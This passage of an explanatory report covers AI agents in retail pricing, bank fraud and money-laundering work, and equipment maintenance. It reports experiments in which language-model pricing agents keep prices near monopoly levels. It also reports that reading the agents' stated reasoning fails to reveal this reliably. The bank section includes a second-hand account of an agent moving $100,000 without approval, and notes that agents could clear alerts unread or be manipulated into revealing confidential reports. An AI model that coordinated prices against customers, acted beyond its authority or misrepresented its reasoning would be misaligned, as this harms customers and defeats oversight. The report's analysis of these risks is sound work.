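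These set-ups differ in several ways at once, so Bichler and colleagues changed the settings separately in the market with slightly different products. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the agent produced probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the raw history with a summary, roughly halved the gap between the actual and competitive prices. With all the changes together, the price was only 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They ran each variant only five times, and results varied widely between runs, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

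The agents' notes suggest an explanation, which is that agents had no reason to fear a price war if they weren't thinking about a rival. When agents saw raw histories and rival prices, they discussed how the rival might respond in 96% to 99% of their notes. When they saw summaries and no rival prices, they did so in only 3% to 6%, and in the rest they mostly discussed which prices had sold well.

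A regulator could not rely on hiding rivals' prices from agents, because this worked only when both sellers used the same set-up. Bichler and colleagues also paired a raw-history agent with a summary agent that chose anew every period. The product cost the sellers 0.10, buyers would pay up to 0.36, and anything up to about 0.13 counted as competitive. When both agents could see each other's prices, the market price averaged 0.356 in the last 100 periods. When the rival's prices were hidden from the summary agent, the average was still 0.26. The raw-history agent kept returning to a high price, and the summary agent worked out from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much. Each result comes from a single run, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

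An agent can do this even when its rival is very simple software. In another single run, a raw-history agent faced a rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after no sale. From the third period, the agent matched the rule's price exactly. A tie splits the buyers, so the rule made a sale every time and kept raising its price, and the agent kept matching it. Both reached the highest possible price by period 21. Many shops use repricing rules not much more sophisticated than this, and a shop that installs an agent might not notice that the agent is leading a rival's rule to higher prices.

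Some opponents were much harder to lead to high prices. One learning program that used its rival's prices priced just below the agent's high price and took 71% of the total profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the agent stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell to about 0.19.

### When the sellers differ

Real competitors rarely use identical agents with identical data. Keppo and colleagues tested how much this matters using agents that ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run. Their prompts gave "patient" agents a discount factor of 0.95 and "short-sighted" agents one of zero.

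| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, but only one sees the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Two patient agents on models of different sizes | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 46% |
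| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 23% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 15% |

Differences between the agents in patience and in data each lowered prices, as the theory predicts. A difference in model size had little effect on prices. The larger model tended to settle on a high price early, and the smaller one learned to follow it.

The last three percentages in the table differ from the published ones because they use a different baseline. Keppo and colleagues report rises of 36%, 11% and 3% for three, four and five sellers, all measured against the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, to about $1.37, $1.33 and $1.31 for three, four and five, so the table measures each rise against the price for that number of sellers. On that basis, four agents raised prices about as much as two did. Three agents reached $2.00, the full monopoly price for a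 market with three sellers. Five agents' prices never stabilized, but they were still well above the competitive level when the runs ended.

So "fragility" is a bit strong. A smaller test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini supports this. Two patient agents charged $2.31, 57% above the competitive price and above even the monopoly price. Differences in patience and data reduced the markup to 36% and 42%, still higher than with any pair of DeepSeek agents. Differences between sellers do seem to help customers, but a shop can't count on its rivals being different. Few differences will remain if most kettle shops buy the same agent from the same vendor and keep the default settings.

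### Does the agent's reasoning give it away?

One apparent advantage of language models over older pricing software is that they can write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they choose a price. A regulator or owner might hope to check this reasoning for signs of coordination.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested this hope on nine models. They measured profits on a scale from 0 (the competitive level) to 1 (the monopoly level). They then checked whether each model's stated reasoning matched its behaviour by testing statistically which past prices and profits predicted its next moves.

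With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98, close to the full monopoly level, and GPT-5 scored 0.56. Most of the smaller open models scored below zero because they undercut each other too far. Adding a third seller reduced the scores to 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.27 for GPT-5.

The agents' reasoning was sometimes informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly stated cooperative intentions and then priced accordingly, so someone reading its reasoning could have caught it. But its reasoning was a poor guide to which rivals it was reacting to. In one run with three sellers, the agents' reasoning referred to all the rivals, while the price data showed only one of the six possible links between firms. GPT-5's reasoning gave the most accurate picture of what drove its prices, yet those prices were still above the competitive level. Across the models, the accuracy of the reasoning was not significantly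 related to profits.

The measure of intent is rather crude. Lee and Park count a price as cooperative only if it is clearly higher than the rival's last price, so an agent that matches its rival at the monopoly price counts as neutral. With three sellers, there were only six runs per model, and Claude's results varied widely between runs. The subtitle's claim that monitoring the reasoning "cannot detect collusion" overstates the result, since in Claude's case it could have. The text makes a more modest and convincing case that reading the reasoning can't be the only safeguard, because nothing in it reliably distinguishes an agent that keeps prices high from one that doesn't.

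### Warnings, penalties and a third seller

Experiments disagree about whether prompts can lower prices as well as raise them. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, two patient agents dropped their average price from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above the $1 cost. Few firms would accept an instruction that eliminated nearly all their profit.

Garra's warning that the market was under surveillance had a weaker effect. On a scale from the competitive price (0) to the monopoly price (1), it lowered the prices set by DeepSeek-V3.1 agents with the first prompt from 0.57 to 0.24. Most runs still ended above the competitive price.

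In a third experiment, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (*Institutional AI*, 2026) studied firms that choose how much of several products to make, where collusion means dividing the products between them. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without any controls, and adding anti-collusion rules to the prompt did not reliably reduce it. It fell to 5.6% when a separate system monitored the public results and imposed penalties that the rules had set out in advance.

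Garra also found that penalties worked better than warnings. He deducted damages from an agent's profit, and the damages grew the further and longer its prices had been above the competitive level. The agents saw only their reduced profits, not the formula, but the score still fell to 0.08. Adding a third seller that chose random prices around the old competitive level pushed the score below zero. All of these figures come from one model and seven runs per condition.

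Neither remedy is easy to apply in a real market. Garra could calculate damages because he had worked out the competitive price from the demand formula, but nobody knows the competitive price of kettles. A regulator can make it easier for new shops to open, but it can't add one whenever prices look high.

### From simulations to petrol stations

The simulations leave out much of what real shops deal with. Demand never changes in most of them, nobody runs out of stock, and customers don't search or wait for a sale. They model a single product rather than a catalogue of 5,000, and the agents compete for hundreds of rounds without a manager stepping in. Some of these differences probably make coordination harder in practice, but real sellers can also share a vendor or a data supplier, which might make it easier. According to Keppo and colleagues, companies have only recently started using language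 models for pricing, so there is not yet enough public data to study their effect on prices.

The best field evidence comes from older software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations did not announce when they adopted it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden shifts in a station's pricing, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to rivals. Profit margins rose only where a station had local competitors and all of them had adopted the software.

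That pattern is hard to explain by better demand forecasts alone, because a single adopter should then have gained too. It is more consistent with the programs competing less fiercely with each other. German stations must also report price changes to a public database almost immediately, so every program had access to its rivals' prices, much like Bichler and colleagues' raw-history agents. However, the researchers had to infer which stations used the software, and petrol is an unusually uniform product with unusually visible prices. The study makes the simulations more believable, but we can't use it to estimate how much a language-model agent would raise the price of an ordinary retail product such as a kettle.

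### High prices without an agreement

If two agents keep prices high on their own, their owners may not have broken any law. The main American rule against price fixing, section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and EU law also requires an agreement or concerted practice. A shop that independently decides to match a rival's public price has not agreed to anything. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for their results because of its legal meaning.

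The gap exists for good reason, because every shop looks at its competitors' prices, and a court could hardly order one to ignore them or to undercut them whenever it can. But the rule is based on the assumption that coordination without communication is difficult and therefore rare. If agents make it easy, customers could pay cartel prices even when there is no cartel to prosecute.

The RealPage cases concern something closer to an agreement among competitors. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data about their leases, which it used to recommend rents to all of them. The department later added several large landlords to the case. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. Under the proposed terms, its software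 may not use competitors' private data to calculate current rents, and may train only on private data at least 12 months old. A court-appointed monitor would check that it complies. The department published the proposed judgment in early 2026. Such settlements need a judge's approval after a public comment period. Tenants sued separately, and in 2025 more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay a total of about $140 million.

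The experiment by Keppo and colleagues supports the RealPage case less directly than they suggest. They point out that prices fell when one agent could not see the other's past prices. But any customer of a real shop could have seen those prices, while the case was about confidential lease data.

California went further with AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more parties that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a plaintiff initially has to show that an agreement is plausible but does not have to present facts that rule out independent decisions.

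AB 325 isn't limited to private data, so a repricing agent that reads only public prices could fall within the definition if two competing shops subscribe to it. A violation would still require agreement or coercion. It is less clear whether two shops share a "method" if each has built its own agent on the same language model. If they don't, AB 325 would not cover the kind of coordination that most of these experiments describe.

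In 2024, San Francisco banned landlords from setting rents with software that pools competitors' private data, and in October 2025 New York became the first state to restrict such software. These laws, like the personalised-pricing laws, regulate a particular use of data and do not prohibit high prices as such.

### What the pricing owner can check

The kettle shop's head of pricing can find out what data the shop's own agent reads, but can't inspect the rival's agent. The shop's agent should receive no private information from competitors. If it comes from a vendor, the owner should ask in writing whether the vendor also serves rival shops, whether it pools their data, and whether its recommendations to one customer depend on data from another. A vague answer is a good reason to look for a different vendor.

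The agent still needs rivals' public prices, but probably not the raw history of every change. A daily summary would be enough for most products. Judging by the experiments, it would also make the agent somewhat less likely to start setting prices to influence how its rival reacts.

The owner should also require approval for the prompt, the length of the agent's memory, the form of its price history and how often it reprices. Before changing any of these settings or the model itself, the shop can run the agent in a simulated market where the competitive price is known. The agent should face a copy of itself, a simple repricing rule and an agent with different settings, since Bichler and colleagues got very different prices from the same model when its opponents changed.

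Once the agent is live, the owner should look at the full sequence of prices and sales, because an average can hide one shop leading on price and the other following. Suppose the wholesale cost of a kettle falls from $42 to $36, but both shops keep charging $60 for two months. There may be an innocent explanation, such as strong demand. The owner can test this by cutting the price to $55 for a few weeks and checking whether the extra sales make up for the lower margin. If they do, and the agent wrote in its notes that it held the price to avoid a price war, that explains why the price stayed at $60.

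The law may not require the shop to act on it, and the head of pricing has little reason to question a good quarter. Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on margins, perhaps in the legal department, should therefore run this check and report the result to the owner. That person will need a record of the model version, the prompt, the data the agent received, its notes and any prices that people overrode.

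## When an agent flags fraud, who may block the payment or clear the alert?

Mistakes about fraud are often harder to correct than an overcharge, which a shop can refund. A bank may cut a customer off from her own money if it wrongly suspects her of fraud, and it may never recover money taken by a thief it failed to suspect.

Suppose a woman pays $60 for a kettle late at night, using a phone she bought that day. Her bank has about a second to decide what happens next:

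1. A statistical model scores the payment from 0 to 100 according to how closely it resembles past fraud. This one scores 83, mainly because of the new phone.
2. The bank's software compares the score with a threshold that staff chose, which here is 80.
3. The software raises an alert and may hold the payment.
4. An investigator checks the customer's history, the shop and the phone, and perhaps calls her.
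5. The investigator clears the alert and releases the payment, or refuses it. In a serious case the bank may also close the account or report the customer to the authorities.

Banks use a similar but slower process to look for money laundering, which means disguising the source of criminal money. A single transfer seldom looks suspicious, so the software searches months of transactions for patterns, and the money has often gone by the time anyone investigates. The main outcome is a suspicious activity report, which US banks send to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), a bank must report suspicious transactions that total at least $5,000, generally within 30 days of first detecting the facts. The duty applies if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that something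 is wrong, so a bank can break the law by overlooking evidence in its own files.

An agent could take over any of these steps, but it can do the most harm by blocking a payment or clearing an alert. It might block an honest payment (a false positive) or clear an alert about a real crime (a false negative).

### Why most fraud alerts are wrong

Fraud is rare, so even a good detection system's alerts are mostly false. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its system catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments.

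| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest payments | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All payments | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The system classifies about 99% of payments correctly, yet only 900 of its 10,890 alerts, or about 8%, concern fraud. Honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, so 1% of the honest payments is far more than 90% of the fraudulent ones. The share of all payments that are fraudulent, here 0.1%, is called the base rate. A manager who overlooks it may think that because a system catches 90% of fraud, a flagged payment is 90% likely to be fraudulent.

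If the bank automatically blocked every flagged payment, it would stop 11 honest payments for each fraudulent one. If the average fraud costs $500, blocking every flagged payment would prevent $450,000 of losses, so the bank would still save money as long as each wrong block cost it less than about $45. A bank that counts only a call to its help desk, at perhaps $5, will conclude that automatic blocking saves money. But a customer whose rent payment fails may have to pay a late fee of more than $45, which won't appear in the bank's accounts.

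The bank could raise the threshold to flag fewer honest payments, but it would then miss more fraud. If a higher threshold flagged just 0.1% of honest payments but caught only 60% of the fraud, the bank would get 1,599 alerts, and 38% of them would concern fraud. Blocking would then look much fairer, but the bank would miss 400 frauds instead of 100.

It is usually better to reduce the harm each mistake does. The bank can hold the customer's payment for the kettle, text her and release the money once she confirms she made it. Most honest customers then lose only a minute to a mistaken hold. The check fails if a thief has her phone or a swindler has talked her into making the payment, because the thief or the customer will confirm it. Still, it makes automatic holds reasonable for ordinary card payments. An 8% chance of fraud doesn't justify automatically freezing her whole account, since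 she would be unable to buy food or pay her rent during the investigation.

### What agents do with an alert

Investigation gives banks the most work to hand over to agents. According to McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*, banks commonly assign 10% to 15% of their staff to checking customers' identities and looking for money laundering. Agents now carry out identity checks, monitor transactions and handle some fraud and sanctions investigations from first alert to case closure.

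Suppose a small import company triggers an alert by receiving 40 transfers from strangers in a month. One agent can retrieve the company's documents and work out who owns it. Another can search the news and compare the transfers with those of similar companies. A language model can then write up the findings and draft a suspicious activity report, and another agent can check the work. McKinsey recommends that people handle only the hardest cases, typically fewer than 15% to 20% of the total, and check a sample of the rest.

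McKinsey claims that one person can supervise 20 or more agents and that productivity rises by between 200% and 2,000%. McKinsey, which advises banks on such projects, gives no source for these figures beyond its own experience. The productivity range is also too wide to be much use for planning. More important, McKinsey gives no figure for how often the agents clear a real crime, and an agent could achieve high productivity by closing every alert without reading it.

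Using one agent to check another isn't a complete answer either, as the lenient AI manager in Anthropic's shop experiment showed.

Nobody outside the industry seems to have published a test of these agents on a bank's real money-laundering alerts. Such a test would be difficult because suspicious activity reports are confidential and a bank rarely learns whether a customer it cleared was guilty. A researcher could hide known laundering cases among ordinary ones, give the same files to agents and to experienced investigators, and count how many of the laundering cases each group wrongly cleared.

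The base-rate example shows why that count matters. Suppose an agent investigates all 10,890 alerts, correctly clears 95% of the honest payments and wrongly clears 5% of the fraudulent ones. People then have about 1,355 alerts left to review, an eighth of the original number, and 63% of them concern fraud, up from 8%.

The agent has also cleared 45 frauds, which are now among more than 9,500 closed alerts. If a reviewer checks 200 of those alerts at random, there is nearly a 40% chance that none will be a fraud and the agent will appear perfect. With a sample of 1,000, that chance falls below 1%. A bank that lets an agent clear alerts therefore has to spend a good part of the time it saves on checking the cleared alerts.

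### An agent that writes the rules

Commonwealth Bank of Australia uses an agent at an earlier stage, when fraud detection rules are written. In an announcement of 24 April, CommBank (2026) said the agent looks for new patterns of fraud in payment data, assesses how serious they are and proposes rules. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve each new rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules.

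Prior approval makes more sense for the agent's proposed rules than for individual payments. CommBank processes more than 20 million payments a day, too many for people to approve one by one. But a new rule that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would affect more than 20,000 payments daily, so reviewing it is worth an hour of an analyst's time. The analyst should see how the rule would have treated last month's payments, including how many honest customers it would have stopped. CommBank has not said whether its analysts run this kind of test or how many of the agent's proposals they reject.

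CommBank also says in the announcement that fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the half-year to December 2025, compared with the same period a year before. It says only that its fraud detection technology as a whole played a role. The bank had already published the figure in February, two months before it announced the agent, and at that time attributed the fall partly to its use of AI in general. It has published no estimate of what the agent itself contributed.

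### The honest customer

Banks can usually explain an ordinary card block, and the kettle buyer will probably have her money back within the hour. But when a bank suspects money laundering, US law forbids it to tell the customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report about her, and many other countries have similar rules. This secrecy prevents a launderer from moving the money before the police act, but an honest customer may lose her account and receive only a form letter, with no accusation she could answer.

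This secrecy is at risk if a language-model agent that answers customers' messages can also read investigators' files, because an upset or cunning customer may get it to reveal a report. The bank should block that agent's access to the files altogether. Secrecy also makes it harder for customers to use any legal right to contest an automated decision, so bank staff have to look for errors that customers can't point out, for example by re-examining a random sample of closed accounts.

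In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect unemployment benefit fraud. This older automated system, which had no language model, compared workers' reports with their employers' reports. MiDAS sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period, so someone who worked in January and honestly claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden income.

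When the records didn't match, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If no answer arrived within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud. Penalties could reach four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state collected them from people's wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its decisions from roughly the system's first two years. MiDAS made 40,195 findings of fraud entirely on its own, and 85% of them were wrong. In another 22,589 cases a person was involved to some degree, and 44% of those findings were wrong. In total, roughly 44,000 accusations were false. News reports often give an error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 cases. In 2022, after the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the victims could seek damages, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle their class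 action.

Of MiDAS's automated findings, 85% were wrong and 15% were right. That 15% is nearly twice the 8% in the base-rate example, and would have been fairly ordinary for a list of cases to investigate. The agency's mistake was to treat an alert as proof of fraud and a failure to respond as an admission of it.

The cases that involved a person had a lower error rate, though they may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still terrible for fraud accusations. Automation bias may partly explain these errors, and a language-model agent could worsen that bias by attaching a fluent explanation to every finding, including the wrong ones.

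### The crime that nobody investigated

Bank of America's monitoring failed in the opposite direction. On 13 October 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against the bank, mostly for breaking the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. FinCEN's penalty was $1.2 billion. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, imposed $750 million, but IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* reports that this counts towards the $1.2 billion. The bank admitted that it wilfully broke the law between 2018 and 2025, though "wilfully" here includes recklessness.

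The failure centred on Event Processor, software the bank had developed itself. According to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), the software gave each alert points, added them up for each customer and opened a case only if the total reached 20 within 13 months. A customer with 19 points generally never came to an investigator's attention. Staff had originally set the threshold of 20 by judgement, and it stayed in place until December 2023. Some signs of high risk earned only one point, so it could take 20 of them to open a case.

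The bank's own tests showed that the threshold was too high. When staff examined groups of alerts that scored just below 20, between 38% and 45% of the alerts led to a suspicious activity report. These rates are only loosely comparable with the 8% in the base-rate example, since a report requires only suspicion, not proof.

In 2023, the head of financial crimes had a senior manager repeat a test that had exposed gaps in the software. This time the conclusion was that Event Processor was "working as intended". After the bank finally lowered the threshold, it reviewed its records and found that it should have filed nearly 8,900 more reports, covering almost $4 billion of transactions. Those transactions were only suspicious, and not every customer involved was a criminal.

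Staffing helps explain the delay. According to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations*, the bank expected the new settings to add about 16,000 investigations a month and require 750 more employees. That is about one investigation per employee per working day. FinCEN concluded that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs.

Regulators were especially critical of the bank's failure to act on what it knew. The OCC found that the bank's system had failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions, and that the bank had known for years that suspicious activity was not reaching investigators, according to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026). The OCC had already criticised the system's thresholds in a December 2024 order. For several years, more than a third of the bank's investigations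 began with a subpoena, a police inquiry or some other outside event. Any bank can calculate that share, and a high one suggests that its monitoring is missing a lot of suspicious activity.

Bank of America said it had invested billions of dollars in technology and was far along in fixing the problems, in a statement on the penalties quoted in Business Today's *Bank of America hit by $1.2 billion penalty*. Its brokerage arm, Merrill Lynch, had a similar case in June. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026) reports that the firm failed to file hundreds of reports over more than four years after leaving a known flaw in the monitoring software uncorrected.

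In *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026), the law firm Jones Walker interprets the penalty as a lesson about relying too much on automated monitoring. The regulators' findings were more specific: people had configured the software badly and then ignored evidence that it was failing. The remedy included more human work, but better settings for the same software had to come first.

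The case is also a good argument for using agents. If investigations had cost less, the bank would have had much less reason to keep its threshold at 20. Agents could review every customer with 10 points or more, and perhaps find thousands of crimes that no investigator would have had time for. But banks would still be under pressure to save money. A bank that once raised its threshold to reduce its caseload could instead instruct its agent to clear anything doubtful, which would be harder for an examiner to spot than a threshold of 20.

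Clearing alerts this way also carries a legal risk. Suppose an agent gathers evidence that the import company's 40 transfers came from people with stolen identities, then misjudges that evidence and closes the alert. The evidence remains in the bank's files, and a regulator could well argue that the bank had reason to suspect the company from the day the agent closed the alert.

American law already requires every bank to name someone responsible for day-to-day compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act. That person resembles an accountable owner, but also needs the right skills and enough authority that the sales side can't overrule them. At Bank of America, the OCC found that the officer and staff lacked the necessary skills. In 2022, compliance staff recommended closing the accounts of an online car auction business that had been the subject of more than 100 money-laundering cases. The team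 that managed the relationship objected that it was "a large and valued client", and the bank instead adopted a plan to reduce the risk.

### When the customer sends an agent

Banks now also have to deal with agents they didn't install. A customer can give an AI assistant her banking password and ask it to check her spending, and the assistant then logs in as her. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a 22 October article for the news site Axios, that agents the banks had not vetted were operating inside American bank accounts.

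According to Gulf News, two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that major banks were blocking outside agents from accounts and transactions, but only Axios reported that some agents seemed to go beyond their instructions and that some had contacted banks' call centres. No confirmed report showed that a customer had lost money. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks that Axios named, said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

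In a more alarming story from November, repeated by Jones Walker, an agent reset a customer's password, changed which accounts could approve transfers and moved $100,000 without her full approval. The firm heard the story second-hand and names neither the bank nor the customer, so the example is better evidence of what banks fear than of what has happened.

The reported number of attempts seems to have been small. Charles Schwab's chief executive said the brokerage was blocking major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. They included Muse, an assistant made by Meta. But a firm can only count the agents it recognises, and Jones Walker notes that some agents hide identifying information about the browser and imitate human typing. A fraud system may be unable to distinguish such an agent from a thief's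 software, so a bank that blocks it may be turning away an honest customer.

Most of the banks are not rejecting agents completely. JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley block outside agents that try to log in. Citi does too, but lets customers share some information through approved providers that can only read it. Schwab is developing a connection that would let an agent look up balances but not move money. That limit would make the connection much safer than a shared password. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to authorise any payment that leaves an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

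Nobody has settled who pays when an AI agent with a customer's password makes a transfer the customer didn't want. Citi, Chase and Ally Bank have warned customers about possible losses, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). Citi also changed its user agreement to make customers responsible for what their agents do. Black Enterprise notes that the banks' warnings don't automatically override federal consumer law.

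The federal rule, Regulation E, limits what a consumer can lose through an unauthorised electronic transfer. For example, if she reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft, she generally loses no more than $50. The rule defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone else starts without actual authority and that does not benefit the consumer. It excludes transfers by someone she gave her card or password to, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it.

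A bank would argue that the exclusion applies because the customer handed over her password, and the bank could not have known that she wanted the agent only to read her balance. The customer could reply that the exclusion doesn't apply because it refers to a person, and an agent is software. That argument could easily backfire, because a court might then treat the agent as her own tool and conclude that she made the transfer herself. Jones Walker concludes that it is often hard to say who should be responsible, since the people who wrote the rule imagined only a person making a transfer.

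Under the rules' current wording, the bank seems to have the better argument when a customer has shared her password. Citi's new agreement doesn't settle the matter, because federal law prevents consumers from signing away their rights under these rules. The customer's case is far stronger if an agent moves money through a bank's own read-only connection, because she gave permission only to read.

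### Guidance that leaves agents out

American bank regulators have long published guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The OCC and two other federal agencies replaced the main guidance on 17 April 2026. The new version advises banks on testing, monitoring and controlling their models, including those they buy from vendors. However, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly.

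The guidance isn't enforceable either, and the OCC says it will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. At the same time, the agencies withdrew a 2021 statement on how to apply model-risk principles to systems used to detect money laundering.

The definition of a model also leaves out fixed rules that have no statistical or economic theory behind them. A system like Event Processor, which added up points and compared the total with a threshold that staff had picked, might therefore fall outside the guidance too. The guidance clearly covers the statistical score in the fraud chain, but it does not cover the agent.

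A footnote in the guidance, quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, still tells banks to use their own risk management to decide on controls for the tools it doesn't cover. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left agents out because any fixed framework would soon be out of date. The Bank Secrecy Act also applies whatever software a bank uses, as Bank of America found six months after the guidance appeared.

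Banks aren't waiting for detailed rules on AI agents, although it is reasonable to delay those rules because any written in 2026 might not suit the agents of 2028. In a spring 2026 report, the OCC said that banks may consider using more agentic AI for material financial decisions, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The agencies plan to ask banks and others for information about AI, including agents. Such a request creates no new rules, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. For now, each bank has to decide what its agents may do.

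### Holding, refusing and clearing

A bank can reasonably let an agent hold a single payment without approval if the hold is short and the customer can end it by confirming the payment. If she doesn't reply, the case should go to a person. A missing reply must not lead to a finding of fraud, as it did in Michigan. Before an agent closes an account or freezes one for more than a few hours, someone who has looked at the evidence must approve it.

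Who may clear an alert depends on whether anyone would notice a mistake. If an agent wrongly clears a stolen-card payment, the customer will probably see it on her statement and complain. The bank can then refund her and trace the error to the agent, so later review is usually enough. Nobody complains when an agent wrongly clears a launderer, so for money-laundering alerts the agent should gather the evidence and recommend a decision, and an investigator should decide whether to clear the alert or file a report. If there are too many alerts for that, the bank could let the agent close the least risky ones, but only with regular checks of a sample large enough to find rare mistakes.

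The agent should not have permission to change the thresholds or points that decide which cases it sees. Its instructions also shouldn't mention the size of the backlog, because it has no bearing on whether a customer is laundering money.

Fraud and money laundering will usually have different owners, perhaps the head of card fraud and the Bank Secrecy Act officer. The head of card fraud should know how many honest customers the bank blocked last month and how long they waited. The Bank Secrecy Act officer needs to know how many cases just below the threshold deserved a report, and how many investigations began only because the police called. Both owners should agree in advance how many missed crimes they will tolerate, and they need the power to lower a threshold even if the bank has to hire 750 people as a result. If someone reruns a test because they disliked the result, the first result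 should stay on file for the auditors.

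## Can an agent decide when critical equipment is repaired or stopped?

It is harder to trust an agent with critical equipment, meaning machinery whose failure could injure people or halt an entire operation. If an agent at a chemical plant fails to prevent an accident, the plant can't undo it the way a bank can reopen a case that its agent wrongly closed.

### From a vibration to a work order

Plants traditionally service machines on a fixed schedule or wait for them to break. Predictive maintenance uses measurements to estimate when a particular machine will fail, so staff can repair it shortly before it does.

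Suppose a pump circulates cooling water through a chemical plant. A sensor on one of its bearings usually shows about 2 millimetres per second of vibration, and one Monday it shows 5. Software compares this with the pump's history and flags an anomaly, which means only that the reading is unusual. The cause could be a worn bearing or a loose sensor. A second model, fitted to records of similar pumps, estimates the bearing's remaining useful life or the probability that it will fail within a given period. Here it estimates a 0.7% chance of failure in the next 30 days. The plant already plans to shut down and replace the bearing at the end of that period.

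The next step is usually a work order, which names the machine, the suspected fault, the parts and the date. Whoever chooses the date can stop the pump for a special repair this week, defer the work until the planned shutdown, or shut the pump down at once if the danger looks serious.

A language-model agent mostly uses these older models rather than replacing them. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents in manufacturing, describes maintenance agents that combine vibration, sound and log data, run diagnostic tools, and draw up repair schedules that fit the available staff and spare parts. The agent may therefore influence the outcome well before anyone discusses a repair date, for example by deciding that an abnormal reading probably comes from a loose sensor.

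### When a repair is worth the stop

The simplest rule is to intervene when the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure exceeds the cost of intervening. If the special stop costs $20,000 and a failure would cost $2 million, the threshold probability of failure is 20,000 / 2,000,000, or 1%.

At an estimated probability of 0.7%, the agent calculates an expected loss of 0.007 × $2 million = $14,000. That is less than $20,000, so it defers the repair. But if the true probability is 2%, the expected loss is $40,000. The agent applied the rule correctly, but its bad estimate led the plant to accept that expected loss to save $20,000.

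The rule assumes that a repair removes all the risk, but sometimes a repair adds a new one. During the Second World War, the biologist Conrad Waddington found that British patrol aircraft needed more unplanned repairs just after a routine inspection than later, apparently because mechanics had disturbed parts that were working. If a repaired pump still has a 0.5% chance of failing within the month, the stop is worth its $20,000 cost only when the pump's current chance of failing is above 1.5%.

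Deferrals add up, as the small price cuts did in the kettle shop. Suppose the planned shutdown keeps slipping, and every month the agent compares its 0.7% risk estimate with the 1% threshold and defers again. If the true risk is 2% a month, the chance of a failure within a year is about 22% (1 − 0.98^12), and a worn bearing will probably get worse.

The $2 million might cover a wrecked pump and lost production, but a dollar figure is a poor way to account for harm to a worker standing next to the pump. The company should first set a limit on the danger to people it will accept, regardless of cost, and let the agent use the cost rule only for risks below that limit.

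### A failure that didn't happen

An estimate of 0.7% could come from a single failure among 143 similar pumps. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 0.02% to nearly 4%, so the true probability could plausibly be on either side of the 1% threshold. A record with no failures can also be weak evidence. If the true probability were 2%, a group of 100 pumps would still get through the month without a failure 13% of the time. A plant would need about 300 comparable pumps with no failures to be reasonably confident that the risk was below 1%.

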